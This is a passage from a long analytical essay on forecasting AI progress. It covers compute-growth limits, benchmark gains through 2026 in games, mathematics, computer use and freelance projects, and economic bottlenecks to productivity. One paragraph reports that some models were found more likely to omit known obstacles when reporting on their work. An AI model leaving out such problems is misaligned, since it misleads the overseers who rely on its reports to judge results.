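3 / 3 = 1 to 4 / 3 ≈ 1.3

unlocks. The forecasts differ because the first assumes that something will keep driving progress after growth in computing power slows down.

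#### How much computing power is left

If training compute grows fivefold a year, it takes 4.3 years to grow by three orders of magnitude and 5.7 years to grow by four, so growth at this rate would end between the middle of 2029 and the end of 2030. Alexander's essay uses a rate of 3.6-fold a year, which takes into account companies' plans for the next few years. Growth at that rate would end between late 2030 and the middle of 2032. In both cases, growth would slow well before 2035.

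Besiroglu had co-written a 2024 study of these limits, *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, which estimated that developers could carry out training runs of about 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP by 2030, roughly 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4 needed. Electricity was the tightest limit, followed by the supply of chips. The largest models of early 2025 had already used something like twenty times as much compute as GPT-4, which left a factor of about 500, or 2.7 orders of magnitude. His "three or four" therefore seems to include some growth after 2030.

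In the interview, Patel put AI's share of the most advanced chip production at about 5%. Buying all of it would give AI companies twenty times as many chips, an increase of 1.3 orders of magnitude. The rest of the three or four orders of magnitude would have to come from better chips, longer training runs and new factories. Besiroglu expected the full increase to take a sizeable share of world output, whereas data centres and everything that supports them then took less than 2%.

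These limits come from money and construction, so they can be raised. If AI earned enough to justify the expense, investors would fund more power stations and chip factories. Once growth reached the limit, it would slow to roughly the rate at which the economy grows and chips improve.

Better algorithms might also lead to more unlocks. If they have tripled training efficiency every year since 2012, effective compute has grown by about fifteen orders of magnitude, six of them from algorithms, or about five for each of the three unlocks. At that rate, the next ten years would bring 1.7 unlocks, with computing power adding 3.5 orders of magnitude and algorithms 4.8. This forecast falls between the other two, but Erdil would probably consider it too high. He told Patel that researchers find better algorithms largely because they have more computing power for experiments, so he would expect algorithmic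 progress to slow down as well.

#### New abilities by 2035, full automation by 2045

The counts help explain how Erdil can expect important new abilities within ten years and still tell Patel that AI will replace remote workers only around 2045. He meant AI that can do everything people do remotely. Besiroglu's list of what might be missing includes staying coherent over very long tasks, acting independently, and understanding images and sound as fully as a person does. One or two of these could arrive by 2035 and be worth a lot of money. But a system that could run a project for a month and couldn't follow a video meeting still wouldn't be able to do everything remote workers do.

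The last missing abilities would also have to arrive after the rapid growth in computing power had ended. If three abilities are missing and each takes three orders of magnitude more computing power, AI needs nine more orders of magnitude, and Besiroglu thinks three or four are available at the present pace. In that case, 2045 is a reasonable guess, but it doesn't follow from the count. Besiroglu uses the same count and would put the date about five years earlier.

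Erdil's date has also moved a great deal. In *AI Timelines*, a discussion from late 2023, his median for AI that could do 99% of fully remote jobs was forty years away, or about 2063. Cotra's was thirteen years, and that of Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, was four. Less than two years later, Erdil had brought his date forward by almost two decades, to 2045. The revision was sensible, since reasoning models had appeared in the meantime, but the date will probably change again.

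### Whether today's models need only small additions

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that much of the ability models seem to lack is held back by handicaps that can be removed. He calls removing them "unhobbling". As Patel put the argument to Erdil and Besiroglu, current models are already an early form of general intelligence, but developers have held them back by training them on text alone. The models have had little chance to learn how people use e-mail and office chat. They get a prompt with a few minutes' worth of background about a job, while a new employee would get months. Until recently, they also had to answer without time to think.

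If this is right, counting orders of magnitude is a mistake. Models might need as little extra training to act independently on a computer as they seemed to need to chat and reason, and they could then gain several abilities within a year or two.

Besiroglu listed some of the earlier work that made those two steps look easy. In 2015, a team that wanted a reasoning model would first have needed tens of thousands of chips, trillions of words of text, and a way to make the model fast enough to practise on. By 2024, other people had solved those problems. He expects acting independently to look easy too once somebody has managed it, after years of work on things that nobody yet recognises as necessary. Erdil added that AlphaZero had also seemed a general method, but researchers who tried to apply it to mathematics made little progress.

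They also discussed an experiment in which Claude played the video game *Pokémon Red*. Claude had read a great deal about the game and could probably have given a stuck player decent advice about Mount Moon, a cave near the beginning, but it got stuck there itself for 48 hours. Patel took this to mean that the model had the knowledge and developers only had to connect it to the model's actions. Erdil asked whether that was easy.

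Neither of them could settle it from the game, because they disagreed about the cost of a fix that nobody had yet made. Their views do lead to different predictions, though. If models are only hobbled, developers should be able to add abilities to existing models cheaply and in quick succession, even in years when training runs hardly grow. On Besiroglu's view, new abilities should keep arriving years apart and become rarer once computing power is harder to add. Erdil and Besiroglu also named specific achievements that would change their minds, such as finishing a new and unfamiliar video game.

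Over ten years, the two views differ less than they seem to, because people who hold either one expect AI to do kinds of work by 2035 that it could not do in 2025. They disagree about whether AI will gain one more broad ability or nearly all of them.

### How far a count of three can carry a forecast

Three unlocks in the past ten years are too few to estimate the rate precisely. If unlocks arrive at random, then by standard statistical methods the true rate could be as low as 0.6 per decade or as high as almost nine. The record is therefore compatible with anything from hardly any new unlocks by 2035 to nearly one a year, even before accounting for limits on computing power.

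The count of three also depends on what qualifies as an ability. Besiroglu leaves out image generation and protein structure prediction, either of which could qualify. Someone who regards reasoning as a refinement of language would count only two. Besiroglu offered his list as a rough illustration in a conversation and gave no rule for what belongs on it.

The length of the period is also uncertain. Besiroglu spoke of ten years but measured the growth in computing power from AlexNet, the image-recognition network behind the 2012 breakthrough. Counting from 2012 gives about one unlock every four years, or 2.4 in the next ten years instead of 3.3.

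The unlocks also did not come at even intervals of computing power. By common estimates, the Go program AlphaGo Zero in 2017 and GPT-3 in 2020 each took roughly 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP to train. Between mastering Go and writing fluent English, the method and the data changed, but the computing power required hardly did. The average of one unlock per three orders of magnitude does not describe this step, which is a reason to trust the compute-based count less than its arithmetic suggests.

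The count still gives some support to Erdil's claim that new abilities will arrive. At three unlocks per decade, the chance of seeing none in ten years is about 5%. Even at the pessimistic rate of one per decade, that chance is 37%, so at least one unlock by 2035 is more likely than not.

But the count gives every unlock equal weight, even though their economic value has varied enormously. Mastering Go earned almost nothing directly, while fluent language created an industry within a few years. Even if we knew that exactly two unlocks would arrive by 2035, we couldn't estimate the extra output without knowing which two.

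## Which missing abilities have arrived since 2025 and which have not

Erdil's prediction runs to 2035, so the twenty-one months between his essay and December 2026 can't settle it, but they are long enough to check whether AI has begun to do kinds of work it failed at when he wrote. The table tracks five abilities that were weak or absent in early 2025. Most of the tests came out after that, and for those the first score is the best one at the test's release.

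| Ability | Test | First score | Latest score | Kind of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning an unfamiliar game | ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness | 0.37% (March 2026) | 81.2% (December 2026) | New ability |
| Learning an unfamiliar game | ARC-AGI-3, Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% (September 2026) | 100% (December 2026) | New ability |
| Research-level mathematics | FrontierMath Tier 4 | about 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% (September 2026) | New ability, by a known method |
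| Operating a computer | OSWorld | 38.1% (January 2025) | 89.3% on a later edition (November 2026) | Extension |
| Complete freelance projects | Remote Labor Index | 2.5% (October 2025) | 15.8% (mid-2026) | New ability, still weak |
| Open-ended research | Verdict of the original researchers | none | both results rejected (July 2026) | Engineering only |

### Learning an unfamiliar game

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a player can work out what the moves do in an unexplained game, what counts as winning and how to win. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that designs tests of general intelligence, released it in March 2026 with 135 small turn-based games. People with no preparation solved all 135, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best among AI models, scoring 0.37%.

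The scoring is harsh, which raises the question from the dispute over emergent abilities of whether the models were really that bad. For each level, the score is

(actions a person needs / actions the AI needs)²

up to a maximum of 1, where the person is the second-best of ten first-time players. An AI that takes twice as many actions gets 25%. But the organisers planned to stop each attempt at five times the human number, so even the clumsiest success would earn 1/25, or 4%. A total of 0.37% therefore means that Gemini failed more than nine-tenths of the levels, counting later levels more heavily as the test does. The models really were failing almost everything.

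Scores then rose quickly. Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, lists 0.43% for GPT-5.5, 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and remarks that anyone who extended the line would expect AI to master the test by the end of the year. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July 2026. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September and that Claude Fable 5.2 led with 81.2% by December. Extrapolation worked fairly well once scores had risen from near zero. It would have been useless in March, which fits what Erdil says about tasks that AI cannot yet do.

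These scores all come from the Standard harness. A harness is the software that connects a model to a game and controls what the model can remember. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. Astra scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness and 62.7% with the Standard harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Faisal also reports large gaps for two later models, GPT-6.2 Astra (100% against 70.3%) and Gemini 4 Argon (97.5% against 49.8%).

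Memory seems to have held Astra back more than reasoning did. With the Standard harness, its score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%, depending on OpenAI's reasoning setting. With the Provider Adapter, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting, including no extra reasoning.

Somewhat older models also did much better with more memory. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports results for GPT-5.6 Sol with the same two settings, preserved reasoning and condensed conversations. With both enabled, the model solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims that score for Opus 5 with the company's own harness, but nobody else appears to have checked it.

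This looks like the "unhobbling" that Aschenbrenner described, since developers got a large gain from existing models without retraining them. But memory wouldn't have been enough a few months earlier. In a test with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game that had a specially built harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one. So the models released in mid-2026 must also have been better at working out rules.

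It is unclear how general that improvement is. ARC Prize credits Opus 5's lead to stronger logical reasoning. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the test's format became public, so the company could have trained it on similar puzzles. Opus 5 improved much less over Opus 4.8 on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. It stated the hidden rules of one conventional puzzle before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on a genre of puzzles. Such training would still add an ability, but a narrower one than being able to learn any new game.

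ARC Prize had expected that even if an AI could solve a game, it would still need far more trial and error than a person. Astra, using the Provider Adapter, needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize nonetheless does not claim that Astra is artificial general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most of life. Its next test, due in early 2027, will require new ideas.

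### Mathematics and research

FrontierMath is a set of difficult, mostly unpublished mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. When Epoch AI released it in November 2024, the best models solved fewer than 2% of them. In July 2025 Epoch AI added Tier 4, fifty problems at the level of mathematical research, and the best model solved about 5%. By September 2026 GPT-6 Astra had solved 97.6%, as QbitAI reports in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), and soon afterwards it solved the last problem that no AI had solved.

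The two Tier 4 scores come from slightly different versions of the test. Epoch AI found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and reduced Tier 4 to 43 problems in a corrected edition. Wrong answer keys can lower a model's score, but they can't explain a score of 5%. If 42% of the original fifty problems were faulty, a model as good as Astra would still have got more than half of the fifty right.

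By the definition used here, this is a new ability, because the models of early 2025 almost always failed at research-level problems. One could also call it an extension of o1's success at school mathematics, since a computer can check the answers in both cases. The label depends on whether school and research mathematics count as the same kind of task. The second description is more useful to a forecaster, because the reasoning models of 2024 gave reason to expect more progress in mathematics.

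AI has also gone beyond problems with known answers. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, an old problem about networks. According to Faisal, the ARC Prize organisers also cite OpenAI's reported proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* calls the Riemann result a claimed proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Even if the proof passes that check, mathematicians still have to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the Riemann hypothesis.

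Most research has no equivalent of Lean. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 on the research questions behind two unpublished machine learning papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well on one paper. Two papers are a very small sample, and developers have released stronger models since. Still, the result agrees with METR's finding in November that models produced no useful designs for new tests of AI.

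Companies' own claims are mostly about the engineering. According to Alberto, OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol by itself carried out the later stages of training for a smaller model, GPT-5.6 Luna. OpenAI now rates GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for AI self-improvement, the first model at that level it has released to the public. OpenAI's April 2025 safety rules defined "High" as roughly equivalent to giving each of its researchers an assistant as good as a strong mid-career research engineer. Such an assistant could save researchers a lot of time and still leave them to decide which questions matter and whether to believe the answers.

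Judging the answers may even become harder. According to thezvi, OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra and its sibling Sol were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. This matters little for a proof that a computer can check, but in an experiment the omitted obstacle may be the reason the result is wrong.

### Operating a computer and finishing a project

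Operating a computer is the clearest case of extension. OSWorld tests agents on desktop tasks in ordinary programs, such as editing a spreadsheet or changing a setting. In January 2025 OpenAI's computer-using agent completed 38.1% of the tasks, compared with about 72% for people. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists a score of 89.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 on a newer edition, OSWorld 2.1. That figure is Anthropic's own, and because the editions differ, the gap between the two scores doesn't measure progress.

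An agent's test score also depends on whether the test gives partial credit. Suppose filing an expense claim takes ten steps, and an agent always completes the first nine but forgets to press "submit". It would average 90% with partial credit and zero if only finished claims counted. So an employer needs to know how often the agent finishes the whole task, especially when finding a missing step takes as long as doing the work.

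The Remote Labor Index counts an AI agent's project only if it is good enough for a client to accept. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, it consists of 240 real freelance assignments in 23 fields, such as architecture, video and data analysis. Professionals took over 6,000 hours to complete them, an average of about 25 hours per assignment. An agent gets the client's brief and files, and human evaluators compare its work with the professional's.

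When the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released the index in October 2025, the best agent matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of the projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, roughly twice Opus 4.8's 8.3%. (The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives 16.1%.) The rise from 2.5% to 15.8% is an increase from 6 projects to about 38. With so few projects, the plausible range for Fable 5 is roughly 12% to 21%, but the increase is too large to be due to chance.

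Some of the increase comes from the setup around the models. The newer ones ran in better agent software, with up to 24 hours per project and a desktop containing more than thirty professional programs. A second agent inspected the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for revision. The testers also gave Fable 5 a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for other models. This is a fair way to measure what AI can do now, but it doesn't show how much of the sixfold gain comes from better models.

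The failures are often easy to miss. One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different cut of stone. Fable 5's version looked far better than earlier attempts, but on closer inspection the prongs holding the stone were not of professional quality. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but the 3D model was crude and had no textures. Human evaluators accepted 6.3% of GPT-5.5's projects, while an automated judge would have accepted 17.9%.

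AI now occasionally succeeds at freelance projects, where it used to fail almost every time, so this ability is new but not yet dependable. How long a project takes a person is a poor guide to whether AI can complete it. On this index, success doesn't fall as projects get longer, and the testers give transcribing music as an example of work that a professional can do quickly but AI still can't do. METR's task horizon therefore can't be applied to this kind of work.

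Even a score near 100% wouldn't mean AI could replace freelancers. Brand and Burnham (2026) object in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the projects are well defined and mostly self-contained. A real client may not know what she wants until she has seen two drafts, and the index doesn't measure the work a designer does to find that out through conversation.

### Two tests from April 2025

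The first of two simpler tests that Erdil and Besiroglu described to Patel was booking a flight. Erdil said the computer-using systems of the time could not do this properly, but he expected them to manage it by the end of 2025. In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which operates a web browser, and advertised it for planning and booking travel. His forecast probably came true, although an advertisement doesn't establish how often the agent succeeds.

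Patel thought that passing this test would mean a great deal, because everything else people do on a computer is made up of similar steps. Erdil replied that everything people do in the world is made up of body movements, and the hard part is combining them. Later results favour Erdil on this point. Models in the same series score 89.3% on short computer tasks and 15.8% on whole projects, though the second figure is from an earlier release.

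Besiroglu's own test was harder. A model would have to download a game that came out after its training, with no tutorials or earlier versions it could have read about, and play it to the end. He said success would substantially change his view of how much was still missing.

OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol has since beaten a much older game, *Pokémon FireRed*, and Strands Agents says Fable 5 did so from screenshots alone. That is a big improvement on the 48 hours Claude spent stuck in Mount Moon in the original version of the game. But the internet is full of guides to *FireRed*, so it fails Besiroglu's condition that the game be unfamiliar. The ARC-AGI-3 games meet that condition, but they are small and wait for the player to move. A commercial game may require quick reactions and last for twenty hours, and the Center for AI Safety still lists playtesting a real-time game among the things AI cannot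 do.

On this evidence, AI has passed parts of Besiroglu's test separately but hasn't yet passed the whole test in public. The test would be easy to run. Anthropic trained Fable 5.2 on information up to June 2026, so almost any original game released since then would work.

### Learning on the job

People most often name learning from experience at work as the missing ability. A new employee who misfiles an invoice on Monday will usually file it correctly on Friday, but a language model that makes the same mistake still has the same weights on Friday, because its developer stopped adjusting them before releasing it.

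Providers have practical reasons for this. Serving one set of weights to millions of people is much cheaper than storing and running a different version for each customer. Training on new material can also damage what the model already knows, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. No separate set of weights handles invoices, so adjusting the weights to fix one habit may change others. A company would also have to repeat its safety tests and tell good feedback from bad, since some users would teach the model nonsense on purpose.

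Fable 5.2 shows how long a model's weights can stay fixed. Its knowledge ends in June 2026. Anthropic released it that November and, TecAdmin reports, will keep it available until at least November 2027. Customers could still be using it then, when its built-in knowledge will be seventeen months old.

Developers work around this by giving the model information while it runs. The simplest method is to put past conversations and documents into its context window, the text it can consider at once. Fable 5.2's window holds a million tokens (word fragments), or roughly 750,000 English words. For longer jobs, the software can summarise earlier work, let the model write notes to itself or search an archive for relevant passages. A developer can also train the next model on examples collected from customers, but customers then have to wait for its release, which may be months away, and they all get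 the same model.

The ARC-AGI-3 results are among the best measurements from 2026 of how much such workarounds can achieve. Within a game, Astra learned what each control did and remembered it without any change to its weights. It recorded coordinates for each button and ordered lists of moves in notes that looked like compressed algebra. Preserving its reasoning along with these notes raised its score by 37 percentage points. In another version of the idea, a model searches a complete record of what it has seen and done. Alexis Fox and co-authors used this approach in the paper that won first place among those submitted to the ARC Prize.

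These games are a favourable case, however, because their rules never change and a few lines of notes can hold everything worth knowing about one of them. Patel's objection in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025) concerns skills that don't fit into notes. He asks readers to imagine teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after the first mistake and handing written instructions to the next. No instructions would enable a student who had never heard a saxophone to play Charlie Parker. Patel had spent many hours trying to get language models to help with his podcast, and found they could do parts of the work tolerably but could not learn his preferences as an employee would.

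He regards this as the main obstacle to replacing office workers. In the same essay he gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as easily as a person by 2032. He also expects the effect to be sudden, because copies of a model working in thousands of different jobs could pool what they learned. In *Thoughts on AI progress* (December 2025), he predicted that companies would soon release something they called continual learning, but that learning the way people do might take another five to ten years. Better memory in 2026 is consistent with the first half of that prediction. A game that a model learns in an afternoon cannot test the second half, which concerns how much a model would improve over something like six months in the same office.

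### Physical work

In April 2025, Erdil gave moving a cup as an example of something he couldn't ask Claude to do. That example is becoming outdated. According to thezvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Anthropic says Fable 5.2 can control robots even on tasks it wasn't specifically trained for, and a video shows it controlling robots as they unscrew a bottle cap and solve a puzzle cube. The model takes in text and images but outputs only text, so other software has to turn its output into movements. On RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot, it did better than other leading language models and most systems built specifically for robots.

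These are Anthropic's own claims. A video of a successful attempt doesn't show how many attempts failed, and tests in a simulator don't involve real spills or breakage. The more relevant test for cleaners or warehouse workers is whether a robot can work in a building it has never been in.

Physical Intelligence, an American robotics company, tried this in April 2025 with a model called π0.5. Its wheeled, two-armed robots put dishes in the sink and laundry in the basket in three homes that were not in the training data. When its training covered about a hundred locations, the model did nearly as well in new places as one that had been trained there. But the company evaluated its own robots and gave partial credit, so a robot that moved only half of the dishes scored about 50%.

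The 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, organised by researchers at Stanford University, offers a more independent result. Teams competed at fifty household tasks in simulated homes, many of which required the robot to move between rooms and handle several objects. The organisers supplied 200 demonstrations of each task, so the tasks themselves were familiar. The winning system, based on π0.5, scored 26%, again with partial credit.

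Both results are older than Fable 5.2, and robots may have improved a good deal since. But neither a partial score in a few homes nor a simulator ranking shows how often general-purpose robots succeed at paid work in unfamiliar places. In Erdil's terms, these robots are about where AI was on freelance projects in 2025, with some successes on parts of a job and no good trend to extrapolate.

### Whether language models can close the gaps

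Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks language models are not a viable path to human-level intelligence. He left Meta in late 2025 to found a company that develops another kind of AI, and he still held this view in September 2026, according to Alliancy.

One of his arguments is about data. In 2024 he compared the text used to train a large model, about 2 × 10<sup>13</sup> bytes, with what a four-year-old has seen. A child of that age has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun estimates that the optic nerves carry about 20 million bytes per second:

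16,000 × 3,600 × 2 × 10<sup>7</sup> ≈ 10<sup>15</sup> bytes

That is about fifty times as much as the text. Much of it is repetitive, since one moment looks a lot like the next, but LeCun thinks the repetition lets a child learn how objects behave. He wants to train systems on video to predict the consequences of actions in an abstract form, without predicting every pixel, and to plan with those predictions.

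He has also argued that a model that writes one word at a time must eventually go wrong, because small chances of error add up, as in the 50-step task. But models can correct their mistakes, and they could hardly complete long proofs or software tasks otherwise. His argument about data has held up better, because it implies that robots would lag behind, and they have.

Others expect more training of the same kind to be enough. Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, researchers at Anthropic, told Patel in May 2025 that AI could automate office work within about five years even if algorithms stopped improving, because companies could collect suitable training data for each job. Their colleague Alex Albert wrote of Fable 5.2 that "robotics will fall to the bitter lesson too". The "bitter lesson" comes from a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton, who argued that general methods with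 more computing power eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge of a subject. Douglas, Bricken and Albert work for a company that sells language models, and LeCun's company depends on a better alternative existing.

Patel argues that developers would not need to pay for special training in spreadsheets and web browsing if models were about to learn from experience as people do. Evidence from Witness that Opus 5 may have learned a genre of puzzles supports his argument. However, a developer may not need a model that can learn anything if it can afford to train one for each of the few hundred kinds of task on which companies spend the most. That would work best for tasks that are similar across firms, and badly for jobs that consist of knowing one particular firm.

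Nearly all the gains since early 2025 came from systems built on language models. Even π0.5 started from a model trained on images and text. This counts against the strongest form of LeCun's view, since ARC-AGI-3 requires a player to build a model of how a small world works, and Astra did so. He can still reply that a grid of coloured squares is much simpler than a kitchen. It also becomes harder to say what would prove him right as developers add video and robot data to systems still called language models.

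The same gains also support Erdil's argument, which never required a different kind of system. In under two years, models went from near zero to high scores on unfamiliar puzzle games and research-level mathematics. A forecast limited to the tasks models could do in early 2025 would have missed both gains. But nobody pays for solving such games, and few firms employ anyone to do research-level mathematics. On freelance projects, which people do pay for, the best agent still failed about five times out of six.

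## Why new abilities may raise output slowly

Even if Erdil is right about the technology, and by 2035 AI does several kinds of work it cannot do today, output might grow slowly. The work AI still can't do could limit total output, and firms could take more than ten years to reorganise around its new abilities. For these reasons, many economists who expect remarkable AI still expect modest growth.

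### Bottleneck tasks

A bottleneck task is one that stays slow or costly and so limits the gain from speeding up other tasks. If software could draw flawless house plans in a minute for free, a builder would save the architect's fee and a few weeks. But the bricklayers and roofers would take as long as before, so the town would not get many more houses.

The size of the limit depends on how easily the cheap tasks can replace the expensive ones, which economists call the elasticity of substitution. In an economy that uses only labour, for example, each unit of output might take an hour of work, half of it on tasks that AI can do and half on tasks that it can't. If AI cuts the cost of the first group to a tenth, the workers it frees move to the second group.

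If people need the two groups in fixed proportions (an elasticity of zero), a unit of output now takes

0.05 + 0.5 = 0.55 hours

so the same workforce produces 1/0.55, or 1.8 times as much. With an elasticity of 0.5, the value Acemoglu uses, people shift somewhat towards the cheap tasks, and the time falls to

(0.5 × √0.1 + 0.5)² ≈ 0.43 hours

With an elasticity of 1, it falls to √0.1, or about 0.32 hours.

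| Elasticity of substitution | Output if half of all tasks become ten times cheaper | Output if those tasks become free |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 1.8-fold | 2-fold |
| 0.5 | 2.3-fold | 4-fold |
| 1 | 3.2-fold | no limit |

If tasks must be done in fixed proportions, improving AI at the tasks it already does adds little output. Making those tasks free instead of ten times cheaper raises output only from 1.8 to 2 times its original level. If AI instead learned to do half of the remaining tasks at the same tenfold saving, output would reach 3.1 times that level. Bottlenecks are therefore a reason to expect less from better language models and more from new abilities, as Erdil does, although they also limit what any one new ability can add.

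Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, find a similar pattern in American history. They estimate that if firms had automated no more tasks after 1950, while machines kept improving at the tasks they already did, 87% of the growth in total factor productivity (TFP) up to 2023 would have disappeared. The estimate depends on a record of which tasks firms automated in which year. Jones and Tonetti got this record by asking ChatGPT's research tool, and they call the measurement "heroic".

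Their model builds on *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019), which applied an older idea, Baumol's cost disease, to AI. As machines make some things cheap, people spend a growing share of their money on whatever stays expensive, so growth depends increasingly on the things that are hardest to improve. Aghion, Jones and Jones also recognised that growth could explode if AI automated everything, including research.

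To see how strong the limit could be, Jones and Tonetti suppose that AI does all the cognitive work in the economy, in unlimited amounts. If this work makes up a third of GDP and the elasticity is 0.3, GDP rises by only about 18%. This calculation holds labour and machines in all other tasks fixed, so the displaced office workers do no other work. If they all moved to other jobs and did them as well as the people already there, the gain at the same elasticity would be about 48%.

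Spread over ten years, these gains would add 1.7 or 4 percentage points to annual growth. Even the smaller gain, 18%, is more than ten times the rise in GDP that Acemoglu forecasts. Bottlenecks limit how far output can rise, but output would still rise quickly toward that limit if AI took over all cognitive work within a decade.

The result also depends heavily on the elasticity. With 0.75 instead of 0.3, GDP in Jones and Tonetti's example would more than triple. They chose 0.3 partly because most studies find that firms can replace workers with machines only to a limited extent. They also note that computers' share of US business income has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even though computing power became vastly cheaper. If firms could easily substitute computing for other inputs, that share would have risen.

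That evidence comes from decades when computers could do far fewer kinds of work, so the elasticity may be higher for AI. Firms can also redesign a product to avoid a bottleneck. For example, a builder short of bricklayers can assemble houses from factory-made walls.

### What firms and workers have gained so far

Software development provides a real example of a bottleneck. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. Releases would rise by about that much if writing code made up a little over a third of the work behind a release and the rest took as long as before. According to Imas's evidence review, *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* (2026), the rest includes waiting for code reviews, attending meetings and coordinating with colleagues. Some of the extra code may have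 improved existing programs in ways that a count of releases doesn't measure. Downloads also depend on how much time people have for new software, which AI has not increased much.

Most firms haven't yet used AI enough to discover their bottlenecks. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports, using Census Bureau data, that about 18% of American firms had adopted AI by the end of 2025. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August 2026 that the figure had risen to 22%. Adoption among workers appears much higher, at about 41% in November 2025. Most firms are small, so a count of firms is a poor measure of adoption at the large companies where many people work, and some employees use a chatbot without their employer's involvement.

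*AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), based on a survey of executives at US firms, describes AI adoption as widespread but shallow. According to Imas's review, the nearly 750 executives' answers imply that AI raised labour productivity in 2025 by about 0.8% in finance and highly skilled services, and by about 0.4% in manufacturing, construction and less skilled services. The executives believed the gains were considerably larger than their revenue suggested.

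These gains are small for one year, but Acemoglu estimates that AI will raise total factor productivity (TFP) across the whole economy by 0.66% over ten years. If firms have gained this much and the effect roughly doubles in 2026, as the executives expect, the economy could pass his figure within a few years. The comparison is approximate, because he estimates TFP and the survey measures revenue per worker, which also rises when one firm takes customers from another.

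The best evidence on workers comes from Denmark, where Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys about AI use to official records for 25,000 people in exposed occupations. In workplaces that provided chatbots and training, 93% of workers had used AI for their job, and 19% reported saving more than an hour a day. Two years after ChatGPT's release, however, the researchers found no effect on earnings, wages or recorded hours, and could rule out average effects above 2%.

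A worker who saves an hour won't necessarily earn more, since the employer may keep the gain or the worker may take a longer break. But the workplaces that encouraged chatbots didn't change their total wages or hiring either. The records end in 2024, so they cover people asking a chatbot for help, and we can learn almost nothing from them about agents that can finish a project.

AI's effect on national productivity is also hard to find. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) concludes that it has been small so far, and that the recent rise in US productivity growth probably has causes older than generative AI. *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?* (Cakir Melek and Miller, 2026) finds that a few industries account for most of the rise and that AI adoption explains little of it. Jason Furman, a former chief economic adviser to President Obama, is slightly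 more positive. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), he sees signs of a small gain but calls them debatable. He estimates that building data centres has raised US GDP by only about 0.3%, because the United States imports most of the equipment.

The pattern economists call the productivity J-curve is one reason to expect larger gains later. When a firm starts to use a major new technology, its staff spend time redesigning procedures and learning new tools. Official statistics count those hours as work but don't count the new procedures as output, so measured productivity can fall before it rises. This could explain weak figures today, but it could also be used to explain weak figures for a technology that never raises output, so it doesn't help much in telling the two cases apart.

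### AI as a normal technology

The best-known case for slow adoption is "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton University. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change most of the economy. They treat inventing AI methods, developing useful products and adopting those products as separate steps. Developers can release a better model every few months, but people, organisations and laws change much more slowly.

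Factories gained little when they first switched to electricity. Owners replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the old building, where shafts and belts carried power to every machine. The big gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory to suit the flow of work, which took about forty years. A firm that gives its staff a chatbot but keeps every form, meeting and signature may be making the same mistake.

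Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. They describe a program that many American hospitals bought to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Independent researchers found that it missed two-thirds of cases. Hospitals can discover such failures only through careful trials, and a more capable model doesn't shorten the time patients' illnesses take to run their course.

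Most offices already have the computers and internet connections they need for AI, so they can skip the equivalent of rewiring buildings for electricity. But they still have to reorganise their work, which was the most important part of electrifying factories.

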